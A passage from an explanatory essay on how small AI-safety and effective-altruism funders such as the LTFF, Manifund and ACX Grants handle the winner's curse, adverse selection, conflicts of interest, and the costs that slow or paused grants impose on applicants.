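Requiring a second approval cuts the harmful project's chance of funding by more than half and reduces the good long shot's chance fairly little. Giving every funder a veto, as in the last row, would stop nearly everything worth trying. Real funders talk to each other and share assumptions, so their mistakes are not independent. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the harmful project's chance would be only 10%, but the good long shot's chance would fall to 30%.

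The curse applies most directly to regrantors, who decide alone. If all 13 of the regrantors that Manifund had in 2025 considered the harmful project in this example, it would have a 75% chance of being funded. Manifund's staff also approve projects, so they can stop a bad one. But Manifund rarely consulted other funders early on, and had asked the LTFF or Lightspeed Grants about only two of its first 20 or so grants in 2023.

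Austin Chen of Manifund defended this on the grounds that consulting other grantmakers takes time. Every question interrupts someone, and a funder who asks several people has to wait for the slowest. If three people each have an 80% chance of replying within two days, all three do so only about half the time. Chen thought such checks were worthwhile for grants above about $50,000. That threshold makes sense for avoiding waste, but a $2,000 project can publish dangerous information as easily as a $200,000 one. Chen also mentioned that a funder could announce it will approve a grant in 48 hours unless somebody objects. This would suit small grants, since the project would wait only two days if nobody replied.

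Chen also doubted that funders should worry much about harm, and gave two examples to show what this depends on. In the first, 100 projects include one that does 1,000 units of good, four that each do 100 units of harm, and 95 that do almost nothing. Funding them all does a net 600 units of good. A review that caught all four harmful projects but had a 40% chance of rejecting the good one would also yield 600 on average, so it would be useless even if it were free. In the second example, two projects each do 1,000 units of good and three each do 1,000 units of harm. Funding everything does a net 1,000 units of harm, while the same review would yield 1,200 units of good on average.

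Chen thought the first example was closer to the truth, and recalled that the prediction-market company Manifold had looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied for its ACX grant. Manifold's case shows that a hit can look unpromising at first, but it isn't evidence of how harmful the worst projects are. Careful checks make most sense in fields such as biosecurity, where a single project could plausibly do as much harm as a hit does good.

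### Why is this project still looking for money?

*Adverse selection* happens when better-informed people choose first and leave the weaker options for everyone else. Alexander discovered the problem after his biology experts checked a project's science and recommended it. His friend Misha Gurevich, an angel investor, asked why the team needed Alexander's money. A startup incubator known for funding its teams well had backed the team a few years earlier but was apparently no longer paying. An impressive executive had also disappeared from the team's reports. The experts had not asked why earlier supporters might have left.

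Some donors to AI safety have made a similar mistake. Several told an LTFF manager that they had funded a project because they were sure the LTFF would fund it and they could do so faster. In several cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project.

How much a refusal lowers the odds that a project is good depends on the reason for it. Suppose 20 out of 100 projects are good, and a well-informed funder approves 14 of those and eight of the 80 bad ones. Of the 78 projects it rejects, six are good, or 8%. If the funder can afford only half of the projects it approves, 13 of the 89 unfunded projects are good, or 15%. A project that the funder never saw has a 20% chance of being good.

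The newcomer often can't find out which case applies. The LTFF has rejected people because their earlier grants produced little, because their research was less original than they claimed, and sometimes because of credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. It rarely publishes these reasons because they may be confidential or take too long to write up, and because other funders might copy its decision without thinking.

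By 2023 the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been sharing some of this information privately for about a year. Private warnings can prevent bad grants, but they can also spread false suspicions that applicants have no chance to answer. An LTFF manager once began looking into some minor warning signs about an applicant, then learned that another funder had already funded the applicant without making the same checks. The concerns turned out to be unfounded, so if the two funders had talked first, the applicant might have lost the grant for no good reason.

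Manifund's regrantors openly discuss the risk that the projects left for them to fund are weak. Neel Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship run by the magazine Asterisk, saying that it had been overlooked and that "there's not adverse selection in funding this", according to Manifund. Gavin Leech supported the training group Apart Research and noted that three similar groups also struggled to get money from institutions. Lauren Mangla and Thomas Larsen each said that the usual funders were less willing or unable to support Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong.

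These comments are useful only if they explain why the other funders refused. A funder that avoids a subject for political or legal reasons leaves good projects unfunded, as with ChinaTalk. But if several funders have examined a group and found its work weak, its difficulty raising money is a reason for caution. Leech's comparison could support either explanation.

In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman calls adverse selection "extremely important" and recommends looking for projects that ought to exist instead of mainly judging applications. In his example, finding a new $1 million opportunity worth ten times the funding bar adds $9 million of value if the money would otherwise have gone to a project at the bar. Stopping a $1 million grant worth half the bar saves only $500,000. Nanda similarly asked Forethought, a group that studies how society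 should prepare for advanced AI, to apply. A project that a funder seeks out is less likely to be a leftover, though the funder may be biased towards a project it found itself.

Funders can also rely too much on each other's approval. Some applicants asked Alexander for any sum he could spare so that they could tell richer donors he supported them. If each funder trusts the previous one, three endorsements may depend on one person's judgement. In that first round, the LTFF offered to fund every good AI proposal Alexander received, and another donor offered to fund the ones the LTFF didn't want. Choosing from those leftovers makes sense only for a donor with different priorities or lower standards.

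### Friends, housemates and colleagues

The people who know most about an obscure project often know the applicant as well. Manifund reports that many of its 2025 regrantors had previously received Manifund grants. Turner, who wrote an essay calling for experiments on what AI models learn from stories about AI, was an outside consultant to the ACX Grants round that paid for Silverbook's novels. Astral Codex Ten doesn't say which applications Turner assessed.

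The LTFF wrote down its rules in the most detail and changed them considerably. An early draft barred managers from voting on grants to close relatives, current partners and partners from the past year. The host charity's rules, also in draft, barred them from proposing grants to their own employers. But managers could vote on grants to housemates or other former partners if the fund disclosed the tie publicly. Under the draft, they had to tell the other managers about a close friendship, such as one where they spent about four hours a month together, but did not have to step aside.

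A critic thought this was too lax and that managers should not vote on grants to close friends or current collaborators. The manager who drafted the rules replied that often only one or two people on the fund understood a project well enough to judge it. If they had to withdraw, the fund would probably reject the project, and researchers would lose out for knowing grantmakers. Another critic answered that managers who withdrew could still share what they knew.

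Later rules largely adopted that answer. A manager with a close tie would normally withdraw from the discussion and the vote, but could give information as an informal referee. If nobody else could judge the grant well, the fund would try to pass it to another good funder, and might make an exception if that failed. The new rules probably kept bias out of decisions better, but they no longer required public disclosure, so donors were less able to check.

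An LTFF manager recommended a 2019 grant to a researcher with whom the manager had founded a software company, and disclosed this in the public explanation. The manager knew the researcher's work well but was badly placed to judge it neutrally. Under the later rules, someone else would normally have had to decide.

| Program | What happens when a funder knows the applicant well | Who can find out |
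|---|---|---|
| LTFF, early draft | Partners, relatives and employers ruled out; many other ties allowed | The other managers, and the public for some ties |
| LTFF, later rules | The manager withdraws, with exceptions | The fund's chair |
| Manifund | The regrantor can still give and may explain the tie | Anyone who reads the grant's page |
| ACX Grants | Alexander turns some applicants down and shares the cost of others with an outside funder | Readers, if the announcement mentions it |

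Manifund's main safeguard is making every grant public, so *Announcing Manifund Regrants* advised people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere. When Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone, she disclosed that she worked for the AI Futures Project, which was working with Lightcone on new projects. Donors can object to a public grant, but usually after the decision. Dan Hendrycks still gave $250,000 to a project at his own centre, a grant the LTFF's rules would have barred him from even proposing.

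Alexander has handled conflicts case by case. In his first round, he refused to evaluate an application from someone he had recently dated. In 2025 he gave $50,000 each to Gurevich's company, which makes germ-killing lamps, and to Nuño Sempere's forecasting team. Both men were evaluators for the program, so an outside funder helped cover the grants. Sharing the cost protects other donors' money, but it removes bias only if the outside funder makes its own assessment. Astral Codex Ten does not say whether that happened. Alexander also turned down some applicants because of complicated conflicts, which avoids favouritism but may disadvantage people who know him.

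Payments can create conflicts of interest too. Habryka, an LTFF manager, also runs Lightcone Commons, which will distribute most of the fund's remaining money, up to $2.8 million. Lightcone waived its usual 5% fees on that money, worth as much as $140,000, to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The public summary of Open Philanthropy's conflict policy covers gifts and staff members' personal investments as well as grants.

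None of these rules covers applicants whom no grantmaker knows. Rebecca Kagan told Bergal she had not returned to the LTFF partly because she distrusted a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles and with little supervision, especially after FTX.

### What applicants pay

The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began making grants in 2022. Manifund credits it with pioneering regranting, which the fund considered the most promising method it tried. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. People who had left jobs or hired staff because of these promises had to find new funding while many others were doing the same. Money already received was also at risk, and Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the LTFF, later agreed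 to return nearly $27 million it had received from FTX and its foundation.

The collapse also hurt people who had never applied to FTX. Bergal wrote that it brought the LTFF more applications and made each decision harder, and that the aftermath overwhelmed at least one manager. By July 2023 the LTFF had about $993,000 in reserve and had recently been spending about $1 million a month. It put on hold roughly the lowest-ranked 40% of the grants its managers thought worth funding, though Bergal expected to pay for several of them after raising more money.

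Some applicants did not know about the hold. One who had applied in late April wrote to the fund twice over the next four months without an answer, and learned of the hold from the fund's public report. The fund apologised and sent an explanation. An applicant who hears nothing can't tell a hold from a slow review or a lost email, so can't decide whether to take another job.

Such a wait is expensive for someone without a salary. One typical LTFF grant was $24,000 for six months of research, or $4,000 a month. An applicant with living costs at that level would need $16,000 in savings, two-thirds of the grant, to wait four months. People without savings have to give up, so a slow fund favours wealthier applicants even if its managers never ask about money.

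The problem recurs with short grants. Because the LTFF's average wait was 54 days, someone on a six-month grant had to reapply after about four months to avoid a gap in income. Someone on a three-month grant had to reapply after about five weeks, before most projects had produced much.

The pay rarely made up for the insecurity. The LTFF often aimed to pay about 70% of what a person could earn in industry, and grantees didn't get health insurance or an office. Habryka thought self-employed people needed 20–40% more than employees to cover such costs. By that estimate, someone who could earn $100,000 in industry would need a grant of $84,000 to $98,000 to be as well off as an employee on $70,000.

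Funders could avoid some of these problems with little effort. They could send applicants an automatic email when a grant is on hold, and decide on renewals before the old grant runs out. Explaining rejections takes more work. The LTFF usually gave no detailed reasons, and when one manager wrote long feedback for an applicant, colleagues persuaded the manager not to send it. Without a reason, a rejected applicant can't fix the proposal or tell the next funder why the last one refused.
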